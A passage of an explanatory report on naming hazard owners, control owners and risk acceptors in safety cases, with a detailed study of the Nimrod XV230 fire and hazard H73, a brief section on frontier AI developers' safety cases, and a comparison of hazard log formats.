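# Assigning named responsibility for hazards in safety cases

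## What safety cases, hazard logs and hazard owners are

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a particular system for a given purpose in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now include them in their safety policies. Every safety case rests on a list of the things that could hurt somebody. For each item, someone has to monitor the danger, someone has to carry out each precaution, and someone has to decide that the remaining danger is tolerable. If an organisation doesn't name those people, or names several who each assume that another is responsible, the argument can look complete even though nobody is doing the work.

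### The terms, on a wet staircase

Water on a staircase is the first example of a hazard in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Suppose people tread rain from the street onto the tiled front stair of an office building. The stair is the system, and the water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. An accident is the unintended event in which the harm happens, such as a visitor slipping and breaking a wrist. Risk is the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity. A puddle on a stair that nobody climbs is still a hazard, but it poses hardly any risk.

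A control is a measure that makes a hazard less likely to cause harm or makes the harm less severe. The Ministry of Defence glossary *Management of health and safety in defence*, updated in January 2026, ranks controls from most to least effective: eliminate the hazard, substitute something else for it, use engineering to separate people from it, change how people work, and give them protective equipment. A canopy that keeps the rain out would rank near the top, while a mopping rota and a warning sign would rank near the bottom. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, such as the chance that somebody slips between moppings.

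British practice accepts a residual risk when it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing it further would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. Suppose a landlord could prevent £200 worth of injuries by buying a heavy-duty mat that costs £300. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the mat, but under ALARP the landlord should probably buy it, because the presumption is in favour of the measure and £300 is not grossly more than £200. The larger the risk, the larger the disproportion must be to justify not reducing it. In HSE's two extreme examples, £1 million is plainly too much to spend to spare five staff bruised knees, but plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. There is no formula for the cases in between.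 Inspectors mostly compare the controls with recognised good practice, and work from first principles where a technology is too new to have any.

If someone wrote a safety case for an office staircase, it would claim that the stair is safe enough for staff and visitors in ordinary weather. The argument would explain why the controls for each hazard suffice, and the evidence would include slip tests on the tiles, signed rota sheets and the accident book. If the landlord then let the first floor to a nursery, the case would no longer hold, because the stair's use would have changed. The Ministry of Defence's definition also ties a case to its use and surroundings, requiring a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. The definition is reproduced in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of ASEMS, the Ministry's online safety guidance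 for the teams that buy and support its equipment. The Ministry expects teams to start the case at the concept stage and keep revising it while the equipment is in service. It distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises the case at a particular date.

The hazard log is the continually updated record of a system's hazards, their controls, their status and the decisions people have made about them. It covers possible accidents as well as those that have already happened. *SMP11. Hazard Log* (ASEMS, 2022) notes that some people find the name misleading, because the log also holds the accidents, the controls and the reasons for judging a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The log is most useful for assigning responsibility because later readers can use it to find out which decisions people made,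 when and why.

Three roles attach to an entry in the log:

- The hazard owner must see that the hazard is assessed and managed from start to finish. On the stair this is the building manager.
- A control owner must put one control in place and keep it working, as the cleaning supervisor does with the mopping.
- The risk acceptor has the authority to accept the residual risk, and on the stair would be the landlord's director, who could pay for a canopy and decides not to.

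Not all organisations divide the work this way. The Ministry's hazard log procedure does not recognise a single "owner" for each hazard, because one hazard usually has several controls of different kinds. It calls for an owner for each agreed control instead, such as the main contractor for a design change, the training authority for a topic in a maintenance course, or the user for an operating procedure. Only the person with overall delegated authority for the project answers for the hazard as a whole. That person is in effect the hazard owner for every entry in the log, which may be workable for a truck but looks much harder for a system with hundreds of hazards.

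The risk acceptor is also called the "risk owner" or "duty holder", among other names, but "duty holder" has two meanings in Britain. In defence, under ASEMS's *Definitions*, it means an individual with a personal duty of care who is legally accountable for keeping risks to life ALARP and tolerable. In general health and safety law, it means whoever the law places the duty on, very often a company. The Ministry warns readers of its glossary not to confuse the two.

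### Responsibility, accountability and liability

If the cleaner is off sick one wet morning, nobody mops, and the visitor falls, there are several answers to who was responsible, because "responsible" has several senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four of them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the widest sense. Anyone whose act or omission was a cause of the fall has it, including the architect who chose smooth tiles, even if it was not the main cause. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the supervisor's duty to find a replacement cleaner. It exists before anything goes wrong. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction such as damages or a fine. The landlord's company may be liable although none of its directors went near the stair. Porter and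 colleagues divide the fourth sense, moral responsibility, into being the author of an outcome and being open to blame for it. They call the second accountability, which means having to answer for what happened.

Responsibility, accountability and liability for a hazard can fall on different parties, but official language often runs them together. The Ministry of Defence glossary combines all three when it defines an accountable person as one who "is liable and holds responsibility" for managing risk. Anyone checking whether an organisation has assigned a hazard properly should ask what the named person must do, whom they must answer to, and what legal consequences they could face, because a job title marked "accountable" may not answer any of these questions.

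Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that a safety case identifies who must reduce each risk, and that lawyers will use it after an accident to establish where the risk was not controlled. The safety case can therefore expose people to blame, but it can also protect an engineer who can show that she did her assigned task with due diligence.

### The problem of many hands

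The architect, the landlord, the cleaning firm and the supervisor all contributed to what happened on the stair, and perhaps the visitor, who was running, did too. None of them can fairly answer for all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about the state, where many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the body as a whole, both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

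Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended the argument to organisations in general, with oil spills and bank failures among his cases. If we punish only individuals, we punish some who could not have prevented the harm, while others "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than people usually suppose, because their usual excuses are weak. "Someone else would have done it" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and no one would be responsible. An executive who could not have foreseen a particular slip is still responsible if he should have known that slips of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong reasons to hurry.

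Even so, he concedes that the individual faults often add up to far less than the damage. He therefore proposes not only looking for culprits afterwards but also designating people beforehand to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the harm. He wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, because the best knowledge of an organisation tends to come from friends inside it.

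Naming an owner for each hazard is a narrower version of the same idea, since a hazard owner looks after one entry in a log while Thompson's overseers look after the structure of an organisation. Thompson's argument is mainly about who can fairly be blamed. It does not establish that naming someone makes accidents rarer, and the wrong person can be named. Ryan and colleagues describe the "liability sink", the operator nearest the accident who absorbs the blame for outputs of an AI system that he did not create and may not understand. They also accept that no one could record every decision that affects safety in a complex development, but they argue that an organisation can map the main duties and look for the ones that nobody holds, that two people hold, or that conflict.

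### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, though accounts differ on when the practice began. A serious accident at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and a new inspectorate, according to *Some international perspectives on legislation for the management of human-induced safety risks*. *Safety Cases* traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965.

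Other industries mostly followed after disasters of their own. The 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy brought legislation on major industrial hazards. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996.

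Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries: automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railways. They describe how regulators, over some twenty years, moved from prescribing technical rules towards setting goals and leaving each company to demonstrate that it had met them. This approach suits fast-changing technology but relies much more on the company's own judgement. Cullen had wanted operators to write the case chiefly to assure themselves that their installations were safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Safety cases have not always served that purpose. Critics have blamed box-ticking safety cases for contributing to accidents, most prominently in the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, and Sujan and colleagues call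 for more evidence that safety cases work.

### Frontier AI developers and what they publish

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They discuss danger in four main kinds of document.

- A safety framework is the developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding whether to proceed. It typically sets thresholds of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels.
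- A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the risks the developer looked for and what it did about them.
- A model report or risk report gives the developer's assessment of the danger, either from one model or from its models taken together. The names and contents vary between companies.
- A safety case, in the sense already given, argues that a model is safe enough to use in a stated way. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for safety cases in their frameworks, and since 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a line of research, publishing "sketches" and templates.

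Feakins and colleagues think most work on frontier AI safety cases uses the term without enough of the method behind it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that surviving the test flights is only one part of the evidence. Frontier AI safety cases tend to start with tests on a finished model instead. Feakins and colleagues come from the safety engineering tradition whose methods they recommend, so their criticism is unsurprising. It still matters for ownership, because an argument that starts at release leaves out the people who chose the training data.

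Their example shows how many people a single hazard can involve. A model may know things useful for making chemical or biological weapons because its training data contained them, and the data are too vast to clean completely. The developer then trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, which works imperfectly, and adds further guardrails to catch what gets through. The feedback training can also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and somebody has to accept that risk too. Feakins and colleagues say that the risk owner decides, and that in the AI companies such decisions are implicit in documents like system cards and in the act of releasing a model. When acceptance is only implicit, it is unclear who accepted the risk.

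A program that blocks dangerous requests may be a control, but it cannot be a control owner because, according to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. A risk acceptor at one of these companies also cannot rely on settled good practice as a landlord can, because the standards are still being developed, so more depends on the judgement of particular people.

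### The order of the work

Assigning responsibility starts with recording the hazard precisely enough that two readers would agree on what it is. From an entry such as "rainwater on the front stair when the street door is in use", the building manager knows what to watch, which she would not know from "stairs". The next step is to choose an owner for the hazard, an owner for each control, and someone with the authority and money to accept or refuse the remaining risk. The organisation then needs a standing arrangement for hazards missing from the log, because a hazard nobody has thought of has no owner. From the first entry onwards, everyone involved has to keep dated records, under their own names, of what they decided and on what evidence. If a visitor's lawyer asks why there was no canopy over the stair, the landlord can then produce the decision and the name of the director who made it.

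## The Nimrod safety case: a fire hazard left open and the people later named

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case, then only about eighteen months old, already listed this kind of fire as hazard H73. The Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a leading aviation barrister, to find out how this had happened and who was responsible. *The Nimrod Review*, published on 28 October 2009, criticised three organisations and ten named people.

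### The hot pipe and the fuel

The Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air between the engines. It reached about 400 degrees and ran through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment that should have had no fuel in it but lay close to a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a second hot duct in about 1979, to supply a cooling pack, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, after which fuel could overflow near the hot pipes. Both firms were forerunners of BAE Systems, which later wrote most of the safety case and was therefore assessing designs it had inherited.

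Haddon-Cave (2013) described the aircraft's last flight in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of taking on fuel from a tanker, the crew had two warnings almost at once, of fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and within two minutes a camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew had no chance of putting the fire out, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishing system.

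Enemy forces near the crash site cut short the examination of the wreckage, most of which later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry spent seven months on the photographs and recordings that remained, and British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot ducting had ignited the fuel, but he was less sure where the fuel had come from. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking coupling the second most likely. He thought it much less likely that the duct itself had failed and damaged a coupling.

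### What happened to hazard H73

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry group responsible for supporting the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser throughout. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the safety case "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. That is a little too simple, because the Ministry's own team gave hazard H73 its final rating.

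Hazard H73 on BAE's list was the danger of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducting. BAE did not assess it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, H73 was "Open", meaning unresolved, and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had settled how serious the risk was. The entry was at least accurate, because anyone reading it could see that work remained. Somebody still had to find out whether fuel could get into the bay, whether the duct could ignite it and what would happen next.

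The project team took over the outstanding hazards and rated each one, a step known as "sentencing". It rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought that H73 was plainly not tolerable, and that the team had rated all the outstanding risks on an inadequate and unrealistic basis. A hazard that could destroy an aircraft can be tolerable only if it is very unlikely. Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, later told the inquest that the mistake was in the estimate of likelihood, because a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by the inquest. A copy of the BBC's report of his evidence survives in an online forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

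In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. It was part of the same ducting that H73 covered, and Haddon-Cave wrote that the incident should have been a "wake up call". But H73 remained Tolerable, and the finished case did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. Once the team had recorded the risk as acceptable, nobody had much reason to spend money on the duct or the bay.

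The new rating also made the entry look settled, although nobody had done the missing analysis.

### How an unfinished list passed as a finished one

H73 was one of many unresolved hazards. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards Open and 30% Unclassified, yet all three organisations treated their parts of the task as complete, each for a different reason.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE's managers gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was ready for signature. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still Open and Unclassified. For many of these hazards, BAE made only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required, and did not say who should do it.

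The project team believed that BAE had done the analysis. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise check them, and it had a relatively junior person manage the whole task without adequate supervision. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave described the underlying assumption that the customer could relax if the original manufacturer was writing the safety case. He wanted the Ministry to remain an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to question what it is buying.

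QinetiQ should have caught the gap, because checking was its job. But it had never clarified its role, and the person it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team had also failed to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor properly to audit the safety case. QinetiQ's signature therefore suggested an independent check that nobody had carried out. The project team probably felt it had two assurances, although QinetiQ's rested entirely on BAE's.

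Haddon-Cave told an audience of nuclear engineers that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, were the most likely to notice something wrong, but none of them had helped to draw up the safety case, and very few even knew it existed.

All this was easier because almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for thirty years. Someone who believes that is likely to see an open hazard as a gap in the paperwork and fill in the form. The assumption also explains how the task could count as complete once BAE had delivered its reports, even though nobody had resolved the hazards described in them.

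Better-defined roles would have solved only some of these problems. QinetiQ would have known what it had to check, and each vague recommendation might have had a named owner and a due date. But BAE's managers could still have kept quiet about the figures. The customer could have guarded against that by reading the reports and counting the open entries.

### The ten people and the standard applied to them

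The Independent reported that Haddon-Cave named ten people, five from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Eight of the ten had worked on the safety case.

| Organisation | People and posts | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Chris Lowe, Chief Airworthiness Engineer; Richard Oldfield, Task Leader; Eric Prince, Flight Systems and Avionics Manager | Poor planning and execution, and a misleading handover |
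| Ministry project team | George Baber, leader; Michael Eagles, Head of Air Vehicle; Frank Walsh, Safety Manager | Weak supervision, unread reports, unjustified sign-off and the wrong rating for H73 |
| QinetiQ | Martyn Mahy, Task Manager; Colin Blagrove, Technical Assurance Manager | No real independent checking before sign-off |
| Defence Logistics Organisation | General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, successive Chiefs of Defence Logistics | Cuts and reorganisation that drew attention away from airworthiness |

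The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports Haddon-Cave's findings that Prince had been prepared to see the customer given a deliberately misleading impression, and that Mahy either signed off BAE's reports without reading them or approved of others doing so. Walsh, by contrast, was a civil servant to whom Baber and Eagles had delegated much of the task, and Haddon-Cave thought him out of his depth. Walsh's case illustrates the risk of naming an owner who lacks the seniority or knowledge for the job.

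None of these posts carried responsibility for H73 alone. Under the Ministry's approach, the head of a project answers for every hazard, so Baber was in effect the owner of H73. He also had to deliver savings, manage a reorganisation, support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keep old aircraft flying because their replacement was late. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, quotes a description of the job as "awesome". Baber said in interview that he had felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed the tier of senior officers above him in the chain of airworthiness delegation. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained what Baber and Eagles had failed to do, but did not accept them as an excuse.

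Haddon-Cave criticised individuals where their conduct had fallen well below what could reasonably have been expected of them, according to *Nimrod Review*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary. The article contrasts this with Annex 13 of the international civil aviation rules, under which investigators seek to prevent accidents and do not apportion blame. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, however, required him to assess where responsibility lay.

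His findings did not make anyone legally liable. The Review was neither a trial nor a public inquiry with statutory powers. In March 2011 investigators were about to refer Baber's case to prosecutors, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011). By then the widows had won £15 million in compensation from the Ministry. Graham Knight, whose son Benjamin died in the aircraft, welcomed the possible prosecution but asked about "the others involved". He pointed out that no person or company had yet been held to account.

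### How the companies replied

BAE Systems said in a statement that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Haddon-Cave described BAE as a company "in denial" throughout his work, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer.

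BAE had a point about the fuel, because without the wreckage Haddon-Cave could only rank its possible sources by likelihood. But he considered the source of ignition beyond doubt, and in all three of his scenarios the fuel caught fire on the ducting that H73 concerned. The company's statement is also irrelevant to the quality of the safety case. Even if XV230 had landed safely, BAE would have left H73 unassessed and given its customer a misleading account of how much was finished.

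Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident is harder to establish, because it is a judgement about what people would have done. Someone would have had to assess H73 correctly, and someone with a budget would then have had to ground the aircraft, change the design or fit fire protection. Baber's evidence to the inquest makes it plausible that the Ministry would have acted.

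### Whether the Review blamed the wrong generation

Campaigners have argued that Haddon-Cave blamed people who happened to be in post for much older failings. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaign website, traces the decline of military airworthiness to a policy that a senior RAF supply officer developed in 1987. It argues that Haddon-Cave received evidence of this but disregarded it and dated the failures from 1998. It also defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up continuously, and that by commissioning one he did more to meet his obligations than they had.

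On the same site, the campaigners object to Haddon-Cave's choice of which senior officers to criticise. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* contrasts Cowan, whom he criticised over a 20% savings target, with Air Chief Marshal Michael Alcock, the RAF's Chief Engineer from 1991 to 1996, whom he praised. The campaigners say Alcock was in post during three consecutive 28% cuts to the direct airworthiness budget. In *Airworthiness delegation*, they dispute Haddon-Cave's description of the early to mid-1990s as a "golden period" for airworthiness.

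Haddon-Cave's own text partly supports them on the dates. In Chapter 13 he attributes the "organisational trauma" to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, but he also describes a "bow wave" of postponed spending that had built up during the cuts of the 1990s. He quotes a July 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet that found too few staff, declining experience and falling morale. The defence review had only just been published, so it cannot have caused those problems. Officials dismissed the fleet report at the time as uninformed "crew-room level" comment. Haddon-Cave also traces the design flaws back to 1969 and the history of fuel leaks to the 1970s, although he criticises no individual by name for either.

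The defence of Baber is weaker. Haddon-Cave dates the regulation requiring a safety case to September 2002, so it is not clear that Baber's predecessors had neglected the same duty. The campaigners maintain that earlier regulations already required one. Even if they are right, Haddon-Cave criticised Baber's team for accepting reports it had not read carefully and for rating a catastrophic fire as Tolerable, not for starting a safety case late. A policy from 1987 may explain why the team was short of time and skilled people, but the team was still responsible for its decision about H73.

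The objection is stronger in the cases of Cowan and Pledger, who had no direct part in H73. Cowan had set the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the forces' equipment, a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. He told the Review that the figure came "entirely from me" and could have been 15% or 25%. He had made no overall assessment of the risks because he expected staff to assess each measure as it came up. He also denied that the target had led to cuts in anyone's budget. Haddon-Cave rejected both arguments. He thought a target of that size was bound to distract people from safety, and that Cowan should have considered this before setting it. That is a fair criticism of how Cowan made the decision. But if it justifies naming him, it is hard to see why officers who presided over earlier cuts should escape the same scrutiny, provided the campaigners' figures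 are correct.

Although Haddon-Cave blamed individuals, he thought the fundamental problems lay in structure, culture and procedure. He rejected the coroner's remark that the Ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". In his 2013 speech, he warned against blaming "the guy with the screwdriver" before looking at the organisation behind him.

### "Paper safety" and the recommendations

Haddon-Cave complained generally that safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases, several of which concern who does the work. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom might never have seen the aircraft. Operators and maintainers had little say. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but seldom whether the argument was sound. Writers set out to show that an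 aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. They gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and the finished document then went unused.

Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective". A report that Cullen commissioned suggested that employees who helped to produce a safety case would feel they owned it and be more committed to its arguments. This is a looser kind of ownership than being named in a hazard log, but the Nimrod suggests that the two are connected, because the engineers at Kinloss could hardly have looked after a hazard in a document they had never heard of.

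Haddon-Cave also drew on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who had described a trap that closely fits H73. Someone writing a safety case claims that all identified hazards have been "acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as proof, when the status of those hazards in the log is less straightforward. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid thought a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, and show where they are not yet controlled, instead of asserting that the system is safe.

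The Review made 84 recommendations, many of them about clarifying responsibility and simplifying procedures, and the Government accepted almost all of them. Haddon-Cave had found the Ministry's organisation so complex that it was hard to tell who was responsible or accountable for what. Safety matters went through many committees, and decisions had moved away from people with direct knowledge of the aircraft. He therefore proposed an independent airworthiness authority, and the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which later introduced a system of named duty holders.

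For safety cases themselves he recommended that:

- the Ministry should keep them but call them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety;
- the regulator and the armed services should write and maintain them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers;
- each type of aircraft or equipment should have one concise case for its whole life, which the regulator would own, and a single risk register behind it;
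- the cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

Haddon-Cave also proposed a much shorter definition, under which a Risk Case would be "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". Bringing the work in-house addresses the failure to understand what BAE had and had not done. But giving the regulator ownership of the case leaves it badly placed to judge the case independently, and independence was one of his own four principles. The new name did not replace "safety case", which the Ministry's guidance for equipment teams still used in 2024.

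## Recording each hazard, its owners and the decisions made about it

For many of the Nimrod's hazards, BAE Systems recommended "further work" without saying who should do it. An organisation can prevent this by deciding whose names to record in the hazard log before starting it. It can attach a name to the hazard, to each control, or to the decision to accept the residual risk, but if it picks only one of these, some of the work will have no owner.

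### Hazard owners, control owners and risk acceptors

SMP11, the Ministry of Defence's hazard log procedure on ASEMS, requires an owner for every agreed control and leaves responsibility for the hazard as a whole with the head of the project. If a truck's brakes overheat on long descents, for example, the manufacturer can fit larger discs, the driving school can teach drivers to use low gears, and the units that use the truck can limit its load. A single owner of "brake overheating" might have no authority over any of these controls, so it makes sense to assign each one to the body that can carry it out.

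A control has no owner until the team has agreed to use it, so while the team is still analysing a hazard, nobody below the head of the project has to do anything about it. H73 was at this stage when BAE handed over its work. Control owners also tend to look only at their own controls. The manufacturer may deliver the discs and the school may teach the lesson, yet the brakes could still overheat because the army has begun to carry heavier loads. The head of the project ought to notice, but may have too much else to watch.

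The opposite rule is to name one person as the owner of each hazard on the day it enters the log. The owner has work to do before anyone knows what the controls will be. The owner gets the analysis done, asks why a control is late, and checks whether the controls are enough together. An auditor also knows whom to contact. The notes to the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for contractors, give some support to this rule. They state that safety issues should be "owned at an appropriate management level" by people with enough authority to get resources for them.

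But a hazard owner can usually only press other people to act. If the entry names only her, the manufacturer may treat the discs as her problem. Shared controls are even harder to manage. One emergency stop button may protect against six hazards with six owners, each assuming that another is testing it. One owner might also have the button moved without telling the others.

Neither rule identifies who decided that the remaining danger was tolerable. In British defence, everyone who controls an activity has a duty to reduce the risk, but only an "accountable person" can judge that it is ALARP and tolerable. A log that names only the risk acceptor is also incomplete, because it doesn't show who must do the work needed to justify accepting the risk.

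A log therefore needs a hazard owner, an owner for each control and a risk acceptor. One engineer can own twenty hazards and some of the controls, which limits the burden. She should not accept the residual risk as well, because she would be judging her own work. A Ministry project could probably do all this within SMP11 if its head asked a named person to follow up each hazard but remained answerable for it.

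### What an entry contains

Before making the first entry, the team needs to agree on a scale for scoring risks, define each status and appoint an administrator to run the log. It also needs to decide how to structure the set of hazards, because every later change must be recorded, and the Ministry warns that this makes a badly defined set very difficult to reorganise. A good hazard description names a component or function and the state in which it is dangerous, such as "front brake discs overheat on a long descent with a full load".

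The log structure suggested in SMP11 has five parts: an introduction to the system and the scoring scheme, a list of accidents, a list of hazards, a short statement of the system's overall risk, and a journal. For each hazard the team records:

- a unique reference and a description;
- the severity of the related accident, and how likely the hazard is;
- whether the risk needs further reduction, and how the team might achieve it;
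- what the team did, or why it did nothing;
- where to find the full analysis.

The list has no field for the owner of a control, although the same procedure requires controls to have owners. A team that copies the list straight into a spreadsheet will have nowhere to put the owners' names. The Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log Contents* (2007), a guidance sheet now out of date, has the same gap, with the same structure and almost the same words.

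American practice comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version of September 2023 as current. The standard calls the log a "hazard tracking system", and slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, list the eight fields it must contain. A contract can require more fields under an optional task. If the contract names no task, only the standard's definitions and general requirements bind the contractor.

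England has two standards for health IT. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, who must appoint a clinical safety officer, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other bodies that use the systems. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, and future versions are likely to be more binding. Participants in its 2025 focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory but thought the means of enforcement were too weak. The public consultation was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, so the hazard log's format may soon change. One published example, the log for the NHS Standards Directory's *Core Information Standard* for care records, has twelve columns.

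| | SMP11, suggested contents | MIL-STD-882E, minimum fields | Core Information Standard log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hazard and linked accidents | Hazard and associated mishaps | Hazard, possible causes and clinical impact |
| Risk | Severity and probability, with targets | Initial, target and event risk | Ratings before and after proposed mitigations |
| Controls | Possible measures, and the action taken or the reason for none | Measures identified and measures selected | Existing controls and proposed mitigations |
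| Proof that controls work | Reference to analysis reports | Verification of risk reduction | No separate column |
| People | None listed | Record of risk acceptance | Owner of the residual risk |
| Progress | Summary of status, and a journal | Hazard status | Hazard status, and actions or notes |

The American list provides the strongest evidence that a risk has fallen, because the team has to record how it verified the reduction. Of the three, only the English log has a column headed "owner", but it names the owner of the residual risk, so a reader still cannot tell who must carry out a proposed mitigation. Anyone adapting one of these formats should add columns for the hazard's owner and for each control's owner and due date.

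### Scores before and after controls

A risk score means little unless the reader knows which controls the scorer counted. NHS England's log template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and its guidance describes existing controls as measures already in place that will remain once the system is running. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) points out that when a hospital introduces a new control, it becomes an existing one and ought to lower the initial risk, although one would expect it to lower the residual risk. Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, reports that organisations fill in these columns in very different ways. Safehand itself counts as "existing" only what the clinical setting already provides, such as professional training, and counts all other controls towards the residual score.

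A related problem is that the second rating in the Core Information Standard log takes account of *proposed* mitigations, so it is a forecast of the residual risk. The Ministry of Defence's standard requires contractors to determine the residual risk once the mitigations have been "realised". The difference matters most just before a release, when managers may mistake a forecast for the current risk.

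MIL-STD-882E handles risk scores better than the British formats do, because it separates three of them. The initial risk is the starting point, and the target risk is the level the team hopes to reach. The event risk applies to a particular version of the hardware and software during a particular event, such as a test or the system's entry into service. Any hazard log can do much the same by dating each score and listing the controls it is based on.

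### Statuses, closure and deletion

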